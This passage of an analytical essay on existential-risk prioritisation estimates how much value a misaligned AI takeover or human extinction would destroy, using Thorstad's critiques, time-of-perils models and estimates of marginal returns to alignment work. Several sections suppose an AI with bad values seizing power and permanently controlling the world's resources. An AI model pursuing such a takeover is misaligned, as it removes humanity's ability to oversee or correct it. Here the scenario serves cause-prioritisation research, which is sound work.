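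These arguments are mostly about AI in general, or about AI that people have chosen carefully. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence of alignment and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work before any handover. An AI that has seized power is different because the seizure is evidence about its values. Suppose 80% of the AI systems that companies might build have decent values and a 2% chance of taking over, while the other 20% have bad values and a 50% chance. Systems with bad values would then be responsible for 86% of takeovers, despite being a minority.

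The argument that an unaligned AI's future would be worth almost nothing rests on the idea that value is fragile. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which questions this argument, presents it as the claim that an agent whose values are merely similar to human ones would generally create a future of virtually no value, "about as bad as an empty universe". For example, an AI might want everything that people want except for anyone to be conscious, and it would then fill space with busy machinery and nobody to enjoy it. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a prevailing approach that treats misaligned takeover, like extinction, as a future of roughly zero value.

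Fragility also threatens futures that humans run, because people disagree about values too. A human-run future may therefore be far from the best possible one, which matters for L because s measures the loss relative to the future humanity would otherwise get. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* gives two authors' rough estimates of the future's value if no AI takes over. One put it at 14% to 27% of a near-best future, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated, and the other at 4% to 7%. If a human-run future is worth 5% of the best possible future and an unaligned AI's is worth 2%, a takeover removes 60% of V, even though the AI's future is worth 98% less than the best possible one.

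In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a page of brief forum posts, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman asked colleagues whether the value of a world created by misaligned AI "rounds to zero". One commenter guessed that human control would preserve about two-thirds of the value that the commenter's own control would, and AI control about a ninth, leaving aside trade with other civilisations. By this estimate, a takeover would remove about five-sixths of V. That guess and Christiano's 25% both belong near the top of the table above. The 80% row assumes that an AI that has seized power still shares most of what people care about, and nobody in this debate has a good argument for that.

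### If someone else took humanity's place

The example assumes that extinction ends everything of value. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell question this in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They think that if humans alone died out, another species would more likely than not evolve high intelligence and build a civilisation, since the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If no intelligent life from Earth spread into space, they give roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe instead.

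Suppose there is a 60% chance that a successor species reaches space, and a 20% chance that no successor does and no aliens arrive. If any replacement would use the resources as well as humans would, extinction removes only 20% of V, and the 4% chance of extinction in the example adds 0.8 percentage points to L instead of 4. The wait for a replacement would remove comparatively little value. By Bostrom's reasoning about delay, 100 million years is a tenth of a billion-year future and a smaller part of a longer one.

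An AI that spreads through space is harder to replace. It would presumably control the Earth, which leaves little room for a successor species, and it would compete with aliens for the same galaxies. MacAskill and Trammell make three simplifying assumptions: each side gets half of any resources that both could reach, aliens use resources as well as humans do, and value is proportional to resources. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that aliens could reach everything humanity could. Setting successor species aside, the expected value of those resources to the universe as a whole is then:

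| What happens on Earth | No aliens | 50% chance of aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity spreads through space | 100 | 100 |
| Extinction, and nothing spreads | 0 | 50 |
| An AI with worthless goals spreads | 0 | 25 |

The possibility of aliens halves the loss from extinction but reduces the loss from the AI by only a quarter. It also makes the AI's future worse than extinction, because the AI takes resources that aliens would have used well. If the AI won every contested galaxy, aliens would not reduce the loss from the AI at all. One reply to Neyman similarly ranks misaligned AI as somewhat worse than no civilisation from Earth, because of the aliens, but considerably better than nobody ever using the resources.

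How much value each catastrophe would remove affects the choice between causes. In the earlier comparison, an alignment project was five times as good as a pandemic project. If both estimates assumed that the catastrophe would destroy everything, correcting them with the table's figures raises that to seven and a half times. The gap would be wider still if another species could succeed humans, since a human pandemic would spare most other animals.

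### The existence neutrality hypothesis

A 2025 series of forum posts takes the idea of replacement much further by combining two claims. The civilisation-saturation hypothesis is that other space-faring civilisations would claim most of the resources humanity could have used. The civilisation-similarity hypothesis is that they would produce about as much value with each unit of those resources as humanity would. Together they form the existence neutrality hypothesis, that the universe would lose little if humanity never became space-faring.

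For the first claim, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a best guess of 84% and a conservative estimate of 64%, based on two earlier models of how often civilisations appear and how they spread. Both figures depend on evidential decision theory, a contested view in which people consider what their choices indicate about the choices of others, including any exact copies of themselves elsewhere in a vast universe. Such copies are more numerous where civilisations are common, so this view gives more weight to crowded universes. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about. It gives most weight to universes where humanity is alone, because humanity's descendants could reach the most resources there. Nobody else would collect those resources, so the post finds the saturation hypothesis mostly incorrect on the causal view.

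For the second claim, the series offers a guess that other civilisations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity would. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* gives two kinds of reason. First, any civilisation that reaches space has won repeated contests between life forms, species, societies and companies, and these may favour similar traits, such as the ability to learn from one another. Second, people know so little about the far future of any civilisation, including their own, that they should start by expecting the same from all of them. The post does not review opposing arguments.

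The series then uses a more cautious 90% for similarity. Multiplying this by 84% gives about 75%, so human extinction would remove only about a quarter of V. The 4% chance of extinction in the example would add one percentage point to L.

The similarity guess rests mostly on ignorance, which is hard to apply to aliens alone. Someone who cannot predict what aliens would do with a galaxy may be no better at predicting what an unaligned AI would do with it, yet the series' calculations give misaligned AI a value of zero. The list of contests gives some reason to treat the two differently, since an AI has not been through them, although today's systems learn from the writings of a species that has. Aliens would also have to survive their own invention of AI. V excludes this risk for humanity, so a fair comparison must subtract it from the aliens' side. If a fifth of alien civilisations lost all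 their value this way, even a 95% similarity would fall to 76%.

### Futures worse than nothing

In the formula, s can exceed 100%, because a future with enough suffering would be worse than an empty universe. If the future after an AI takeover were half as bad as V is good, the takeover would remove 150% of V. With a 16% chance of takeover and a 4% chance of extinction, L would be 28%, which is more than the 20% probability of a catastrophe.

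An AI could create such a future without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour efficiently, and an AI indifferent to suffering might, for the same reason, build vast numbers of digital workers that feel pain. Greenblatt mentions another route, in which an AI acquires odd preferences about humans during training. He thinks some of the results could be worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than suffering caused on purpose.

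In the replies to Neyman, commenters disagree about how much weight this deserves. One commenter's best guess is that a universe controlled by misaligned AI has negative expected value, partly because they give some weight to ethical views that put reducing suffering first. Another sees no strong reason to expect extreme suffering and thinks incidental suffering would be far less intense than the good an AI could create deliberately. But this commenter also suggests that the worst use of a given amount of computing might be five times as bad as the best use is good.

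Even a 1% chance of a future five times as bad as V is good would add six points to L, more than the 4% chance of extinction does. Someone who takes such futures seriously therefore has to base much of the estimate on outcomes about which there is almost no evidence.

V could also be negative. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the future is worth having if humanity survives. If it isn't, the case for preventing extinction reverses, though the case for alignment may not. Suppose a human-run future is worth −10, an unaligned AI's future −50, and extinction followed by nothing 0. Preventing the takeover gains 40, while preventing the extinction loses 10. Subtracting one value from another is clearer here than working with shares, because a share of a negative number is easy to misread. If aliens would use the same resources after our extinction to create a future worth −50, a human-run future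 at −10 would be better than extinction.

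## How long the future lasts if this catastrophe is avoided

Bostrom's lowest estimate of V, 10^16 lives, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time and each living for a hundred years. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^-8). The estimate leaves out minds that might run on computers.

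This arithmetic assumes that preventing a catastrophe secures the whole billion years. But humanity could survive the arrival of advanced AI and still destroy itself later with an engineered virus or a technology nobody has thought of yet. The value of preventing one catastrophe therefore depends on how likely later ones are. Thorstad, the philosopher who questioned the arguments about power-seeking AI, also objects to the longtermist case on this point. He argues that the more dangerous people believe the future to be, the less value they should see in making this century safer, unless they also believe that the danger will soon pass.

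### A world that stays dangerous

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

**v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r**

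If existential risk stays at 20% per century, a little above Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, the expected length of the future is only four centuries. If it stays at 0.1%, the expected length is 999 centuries.

If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = fv, which does not depend on the level of risk. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, it adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and at 2%, it adds 0.2 points to the chance of one worth fifty. In the general formula, a higher L brings a lower V, and their product never exceeds one century.

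Pessimism about the risk weakens the case for the work even more if the work removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction. Removing one point adds 50 years to the future on average when the risk is 2%, but only 5 years when it is 20%.

The obvious complaint is that later centuries may be worth far more than this one, because more people could live in them and live better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. In the linear version, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, and the gain becomes fv/r. In the quadratic version it is worth a hundred times as much, and the gain is fv(2 − r)/r². In the cubic version, which might describe a civilisation expanding through space in all directions, it is worth a thousand times as much. A 10% cut in this century's risk then has these values:

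| Growth in value | 20% risk per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

If extinction risk stays high, future growth adds little to the expected value of avoiding this catastrophe, because humanity probably won't survive to see most of it. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 1% chance of lasting twenty.

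Making every future century safer also doesn't help much. Lowering the risk by a fraction f in all centuries gains f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. If that risk is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries. Permanently removing all risk would have infinite value in this model, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

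These numbers may still be large enough to justify significant effort, though they are far from astronomical. Five centuries with eight billion people alive contain about 50 billion lives of 80 years. If one person could save 1 in 20,000 of those lives, as Christiano estimated in 2019, the gain would be 2.5 million lives. If his estimate were a thousand times too high, the gain would be 2,500 lives, still more than the 1,000 a person might save over a career by funding health programmes. If the world stays dangerous permanently, the case depends on how much one person can achieve, because V is no longer large enough to make up for a tiny effect.

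### Three corrections to published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to the figures that longtermists quote. He begins with Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. For it to save 10^-8 of a billion-year future, it has to be a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long requires

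**(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8**

which gives a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad's draft has 1.6.) That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists give for this century, so a reduction that sounds tiny is actually enormous. It is also mostly out of the hands of people alive today. If one generation runs a 10% risk and the target is an average of one in a million, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it.

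Thorstad is right that people can mainly influence the risks close to them, but his calculation assumes that the risk stays constant over time. If humanity instead has a one in ten chance of lasting the full billion years once it survives this century, then lowering this century's risk by 10^-7, a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, is enough to raise the chance of lasting that long by Bostrom's 10^-8. A small change now can therefore have the effect Bostrom describes if the danger falls later, but his arithmetic doesn't show whether it will.

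The second mistake is to ignore background risk, which is the risk from all the dangers that a project does not address. Thorstad's example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of a $250 billion programme against biological threats. They assumed that the programme would reduce the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%, and that if humanity avoided extinction, the Earth would support a population of ten billion for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. They estimated how often such a catastrophe would happen in three ways, and calculated a cost per life-year saved for each.

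Thorstad recalculates those costs for a world where extinction risks total 20% per century. He then corrects Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that the programme lowers biological risk in every future century, limiting the effect to this one. If b is the biological risk per century, the programme now saves 10^12 × 0.01b/r life-years, where 10^12 is the number of life-years in a century.

| Biological extinctions expected per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk and an effect this century only |
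|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

The draft has $5.00 where the formula gives $0.50. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, on Thorstad's reading of figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Nearly all the original estimates are below that cost, but none of those in the last column are. If total risk is only 1% per century, the estimates based on the most frequent catastrophes are still below it after both corrections.

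The same corrections weaken the case for AI work less, because the estimates of AI risk are much higher. If AI accounts for ten of the twenty percentage points, a 1% relative cut in AI risk this century saves five billion life-years in this model. At $100 per life-year, that would justify spending $500 billion. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.2%, it would justify a fiftieth of that, or $10 billion.

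Thorstad's third correction concerns population. Estimates like Bostrom's count how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support. Demographers, who try to predict how many people there will be, are fairly confident that the world's population will peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projections Thorstad uses, calculate that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity off. MacAskill's figure, which assumes that Earth has a population of ten billion for 500 million years, is more than a million times higher.

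High-fertility groups might eventually reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and that washing machines and disposable nappies have not stopped the trend. He also tests a much more hopeful model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which people start settling the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compared spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on health programmes, and found that preventing extinction does more good if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes that each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends settlers to the next star, five light-years away. That makes the expansion twenty times slower and lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

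A demographic forecast over thousands of years is fragile, and it applies only to humans. Thorstad points out that digital minds, if people build them and program them to value expansion, would be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. A longtermist who expects AI to transform the world this century therefore has less reason to rely on human birth rates, but must also believe that digital minds can have lives worth counting.

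### If the danger passes

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. It is the most promising way to argue that the future is valuable even though present risk is high. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought many civilisations might gain the power to destroy themselves before they learned to control it.

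Suppose that only this century is perilous and that every later century carries a much smaller risk, r_later. People who survive this century then have a future worth v/r_later, counting the present century, and a cut of f in this century's risk gains:

**f × r × v / r_later**

Cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. If the risk in each later century is 0.01%, the future lasts 10,000 centuries on average, and the gain is 200v, where v is the value of one century. If the later risk is 1%, the gain is only 2v. Although a fall in risk from 20% to 1% per century would be a remarkable achievement, the risk would have to fall much further for the gain to be very large.

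The perilous period also has to be short. The columns for longer periods below come from *High risk, low reward*, and the first follows from the formula above:

| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to try very hard to survive if the danger lasts a weekend. But if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

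If only one century is perilous, a higher present risk once again makes the work more valuable, because the gain is proportional to r, the risk in that century. With N perilous centuries, each with risk r, the gain is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which is highest when r equals 1/N. That is 50% for two centuries and 10% for ten. Above that level, surviving this century helps less and less because the remaining ones are so dangerous.

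The time of perils can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to one perilous century followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 95% chance to the simple model, in which the risk stays at 20%. The expected gain from a 10% cut is 0.05 × 200v + 0.95 × 0.1v, or about 10v. That is a hundred times the simple model's answer, and 99% of it comes from the less likely scenario. That scenario would contribute more than half of the gain at any probability above about 1 in 2,000. But if the later risk is 1% per century instead of 0.01%, giving the scenario a 5% chance only doubles the gain, from 0.1v to about 0.2v.

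Thorstad concludes that the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis are inconclusive. To defeat the longtermist case, he would need to show that the hypothesis is very unlikely, because it could easily still have a 5% chance of being true. His supporters can reply that 5% isn't a neutral starting point, since people can imagine any number of scenarios with enormous value and cannot give 5% to all of them. A 5% credence needs some reason to think that risk will fall.

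History gives a weak reason to expect a high risk of extinction to fall. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, which would be practically impossible if the risk had been 20% in each, so a high risk today must be new. Other things that have risen recently have come down again. But the usual explanation for the rise in risk is technology, and people do not normally forget how to make dangerous things. Future inventions may well be more dangerous than present ones.

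### Why AI might end the perilous period

*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect safety, one of which is that humanity will become wiser. As an example, Thorstad considers all countries acting as one, so that each cares about everyone's survival and not just its own people's. China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so this would make the problem less than seven times as important to them. Even for a country with 5%, the factor would be only twenty, but reducing the risk from 20% to 0.01% requires a factor of 2,000.

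Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which people who grow richer gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments. His main objection is that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists worry about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and pessimists think they currently don't. Safety technology can also be dangerous itself. Ord, for instance, opposes research into deflecting asteroids, because people who could steer one away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

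The third is space settlement. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI able to control the whole Earth. A civilisation spread over many light-years would be safer, but he expects spreading that far to take many millennia.

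None of these reasons involves AI, which Thorstad deliberately left out. A footnote in *High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had likewise rejected only arguments that do not appeal to AI. This is a large gap for anyone deciding whether to work on AI risk, since many longtermists expect AI to end the danger.

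Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most careful version of their argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. Governments in the past have fallen for a handful of reasons, and AGI could remove most of them:

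- Leaders die, and their successors want something different. AI systems need not die, and an institution could store its goals digitally in many places. With error correction, the chance of losing them to random damage becomes tiny even over billions of years.
- Officials change their minds, or soldiers join a revolt. Aligned AI systems could do this work instead. If their values might have drifted, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, explain the situation and ask for its judgement.
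- Foreign powers invade. An institution with no military or economic rival would not face this danger, and it could watch for anyone trying to build weapons of mass destruction.
- Natural disasters strike. The worst of them threaten humans mainly by blocking sunlight for a few years, which an AI civilisation with other sources of energy could survive.

A stronger alien civilisation could still end such an institution, and running out of usable resources would end it. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

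If an institution kept humanity safe for about a million years, the later risk would be roughly 0.01% per century, the figure that produced the gain of 200v. If it kept humanity safe for a trillion years, the gain would rise to 200 million v. Lasting institutions would also remove the need to persuade 100,000 later generations to be careful, because a single generation could set the rules and AI systems could enforce them.

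*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what is feasible, but it gives some reasons why people might choose stability. AGI could speed up technological change and conflict so much that a person might live through the equivalent of centuries of turmoil. Leaders who merely wanted to survive would then have to make their societies far more stable than any today, and once they had done so, they could extend that stability with little extra effort. Also, a society with some fixed chance each year of becoming permanently stable will eventually do so if it lasts long enough.

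An institution's stability is valuable only if its aims are good. A dictatorship could use AI to preserve itself for a million years, just as a democracy could, and that would be an existential catastrophe. An AI that had seized power could use the same methods, which is one reason to expect a takeover to be permanent. Like Ord's asteroid deflectors, a system strong enough to protect the whole world could also be used to ruin it.

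All of this also requires aligned AI. The work that prevents an AI catastrophe would therefore help to create the means of preventing later ones, which isn't true of work on pandemics or nuclear war. But humanity could also avoid an AI catastrophe by never building advanced AI. It would then still face engineered viruses and other dangers, without the tools that aligned AI may provide to end the perilous period, and its future would look more like the simple model.

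Another reason the two halves of the hypothesis belong together for AI is that AI can seize control of the world only if it is extremely capable, and an equally capable aligned AI could probably do a great deal to protect the world. Someone who finds the protection far-fetched should usually find the takeover less likely too. The inference isn't perfect, since destroying things is generally easier than guarding them for a million years. But it makes a 5% credence much easier to defend for AI than for a danger such as synthetic biology.

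### Replies to Thorstad

A blog post, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, defends the longtermist case with a calculation. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a state of near-zero risk is possible and that, if it is, people who prevent one catastrophe have only a 10% chance of surviving others long enough to reach it. Preventing the catastrophe is then a hundredth as valuable as it would be if it guaranteed safety, which would still leave 10^14 of Bostrom's 10^16 lives.

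This is a good answer to the claim that background risk makes the future's value modest, but the post's argument about much larger populations is weaker. It starts with an estimate of 10^52 future people. Even if that estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is still 10^48. The post argues that nobody can be sure that the probability of a huge future falls as fast as its size grows, and that any doubt about this leaves the expected value enormous. One commenter objects that expected payoffs commonly do fall as the promised reward gets larger, and sees no reason why astronomical rewards should be an exception. A later section discusses whether anyone should act on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, a problem that does not apply to the two 10% chances.

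Another commenter makes the more damaging point that the original argument now needs more assumptions. It used to need only a dangerous technology and a large number of future people, but after the reply to Thorstad it also needs a technology that can reduce all other risks to almost nothing if people use it well. The commenter thinks this will put off many people, including funders, and will not persuade anyone who disbelieves in superintelligence. That seems correct, although it is a smaller problem for AI work, whose supporters mostly already believe in very powerful AI.

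The post also argues that the future doesn't need to be long to be valuable. A space civilisation that was certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years might still create immense value first, for instance by running vast numbers of happy digital minds. Thorstad's own tables support this. At a 20% risk per century, the expected number of future lives on Earth falls from Bostrom's 10^16 to four billion. But if the solar system could support 10^19 lives per century, which is one estimate in the paper, the expected number at the same risk is still 4 × 10^19. This only helps if expansion into space begins within the next few centuries, before the accumulated risk becomes too great, which is very unlikely with human settlers but at least conceivable with advanced AI.

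### The Rethink Priorities model

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Arvo Muñoz Morán of the research group Rethink Priorities, gives the most flexible version of these calculations. Its model measures time in years rather than centuries, so it can represent actions whose effects last only a short time. It also lets the risk and value of each year vary in any way over time.

In one worked example, the risk is 0.2229% per year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and then 0.01% per year, or about 1% per century. An action that halves the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's. Halving the risk of extinction would be extraordinary, so Muñoz Morán also gives results for a relative cut of only 0.01%. If that cut lasts five years, its value in years of the present world is:

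| Path of risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Rapid growth up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One time of perils | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two times of perils | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The smallest figure, 0.0005 years, is a little over four hours. Across eight billion people, that is still about four million life-years, which would cost $400 million at the $100 benchmark. The largest figure is about a hundred million times greater. Neither growth nor a time of perils alone accounts for this range. A time of perils multiplies the gain by 18 if value stays constant and by about 160,000 if value grows cubically, because the safe period then contains nearly all the value.

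The last column goes against Thorstad's claim that growth cannot make risk reduction highly valuable to a pessimist. When value rises quickly to a high limit, a very small cut in risk yields a gain of 180 years, even with a constant risk of 20% per century. The result depends on how high the limit is and how soon value approaches it, and Muñoz Morán chose these settings as illustrations, not forecasts. Still, it shows that a pessimist who expects AI to bring explosive growth within decades can value risk reduction highly without believing in lasting safety.

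If humanity survives AI but enters a second time of perils centuries later, the gain from reducing AI risk falls by less than a fifth. Most of the gain therefore remains even if the hypothesis is wrong that this is the last perilous period, as long as such periods are few and the risk between them is very low.

The model also lets users vary how long an action lowers the risk. In the time of perils scenario with constant value, extending the effect from five years to fifty makes the action ten times as valuable. Extending it from fifty years to five hundred multiplies the value by only 2.3, presumably because most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of many actions last even fifty years, since laws change and someone else would often have done the same thing a little later.

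## How much additional work lowers the risk

V and L give the size of the stake. How much one more person can lower the risk depends on the elasticity, the percentage fall in risk for each 1% of extra effort. A negative elasticity would mean that the work raises the risk, a possibility covered in a later section. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Estimates of the elasticity therefore come from assumptions about how quickly returns diminish.

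### The average and the next person

Christiano gets 1 in 20,000 by dividing what a thousand people achieve together by a thousand. Spread over 20 years, that is an average of 2.5 millionths of the future per person-year (one person's full-time work for a year). The marginal effect, or what one more person adds, equals this average only if the last person-year achieves as much as the first.

Around 2022, a prospective researcher published an estimate of the value of a career in AI safety. The researcher assumed that the research community would have a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI was misaligned by default, and divided that chance by the expected number of researchers to get each person's contribution. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have, so a newcomer to the larger group adds less than the average.

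The commenter proposed that each doubling of total work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage, and gave 5% to 10% as an example. That corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.07 to 0.15. If people have already done 10,000 person-years of work and the remaining risk is 10%, one more person-year is worth 0.7 to 1.5 millionths of the future. Twenty person-years would save between 1 part in 68,000 and 1 part in 33,000 of it.

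Another commenter replied that the field did not yet have 500 people, so an average over a larger future field would understate what a newcomer could do. This is right only if the other people might not come. If a thousand people will join regardless of what the newcomer does, the newcomer is in effect adding the last person-years rather than the first. The same commenter doubted that anyone could draw the curve. A brilliant researcher might have no hope of solving alignment alone, while an organisation of them might manage it. In that case, returns would rise before they fell.

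Researchers also differ in how much they contribute. Suppose a tenth of them produce 80% of the progress. The other nine-tenths then produce about 22% as much per person as the average for the whole field. Someone who doesn't know which group they belong to can still use that average in an expected-value calculation, but after a year or two in the field they should have a better idea and should adjust the estimate.

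### A problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt has a more principled way to estimate the marginal effect. Suppose nobody knows how much work a problem needs, and its difficulty is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude within some range. If alignment needs between 100 and 1,000,000 person-years, there are four such orders of magnitude, and each has a 25% chance of containing the answer:

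- 100 to 1,000 person-years
- 1,000 to 10,000
- 10,000 to 100,000
- 100,000 to 1,000,000

A field that does 1,000 person-years of work has a 25% chance of success. With 10,000 its chance is 50%, and with 100,000 it is 75%. Each further 25 points costs ten times as much work in total as the last. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, so economists call these logarithmic returns. For a total effort E and a range from a to b, the formulas are:

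**chance of success = ln(E/a) / ln(b/a)**

**chance added by one more person-year = 1 / (E × ln(b/a))**

In the example, ln(b/a) is 9.2. After 10,000 person-years of work, one more person-year adds about a 1 in 92,000 chance of success. If 10% of the future is at stake, that extra year is worth about 1.1 millionths of the future, and 20 years of one person's work is worth about 1 part in 46,000. The first 10,000 person-years were worth an average of 5 millionths each, so the next one is worth less than a quarter as much. Applying the same ratio to Christiano's figure of 1 in 20,000 would give about 1 in 92,000.

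The 10% is the loss humanity would suffer if nobody did any of this work. The calculation also assumes nobody can tell whether the first 10,000 person-years were enough. If people know the problem is still unsolved and 10% is still at stake, they can rule out the easier half of the range. The next person-year is then worth 2.2 millionths, and 20 years are worth 1 part in 23,000, which is close to Christiano's original figure.

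The choice of range matters less than one might expect. The following values are in millionths of the future per person-year, again with 10% at stake:

| Range of possible difficulty, in person-years | After 1,000 person-years | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 200,000 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 100 to 1 million | 11 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 to 1 billion | 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Widening the range of possible difficulty from four orders of magnitude to nine cuts the estimated effect of additional work by a little more than half, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the range. A tenfold increase in others' work cuts it by nine-tenths. Someone estimating the value of joining should therefore spend more time on the size of the field than on the difficulty of the problem.

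Alignment may be many problems instead of one. Cotton-Barratt shows that a field with many problems also has roughly logarithmic returns if their difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single solution is worth far more than the rest. The order in which people tackle the problems makes little difference. In one of his simulations, researchers work on a hundred problems at once, knowing nothing about them. After 1,000 units of effort, the return to further work is about a quarter of what it was after 200 units, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns.

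There is some evidence of logarithmic returns in real fields. If returns are logarithmic, progress should follow a straight line over time when resources grow exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have roughly followed a straight line while spending grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number in mature fields, but with its square root, which flattens more slowly, in young ones. With square-root returns, the next person achieves half as much as the average person, and Christiano's figure falls only to 1 in 40,000. Alignment research is young enough that the square root may be the better guide, although the number of good researchers is a doubtful measure of progress.

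### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Tractability therefore stays the same as a field grows, and only neglectedness, also called uncrowdedness, falls among Cotton-Barratt's three factors. Each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success in the example with four orders of magnitude, and 3.3 with nine.

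The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses a baseline in which each doubling of resources adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving a problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources, for a 10% chance of a solution. Few solvable problems seem that hard. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but somebody has usually taken such opportunities already. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore lie within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability, though they can differ far more in scale.

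If this is right, someone who believes that AI threatens 300 times as much value as another problem cannot easily offset that difference by saying that alignment is probably harder. They would need a specific reason to think the next doubling of effort will achieve almost nothing.

Such reasons exist. One commenter calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know nothing about the structure of a problem, and gives COVID vaccines as a case where people knew more. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the virus appeared, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have vaccinated billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Clearing a pile of rubbish from a garden is the other extreme. Each extra dollar removes about as much rubbish as the last, so the size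 of the existing budget is irrelevant.

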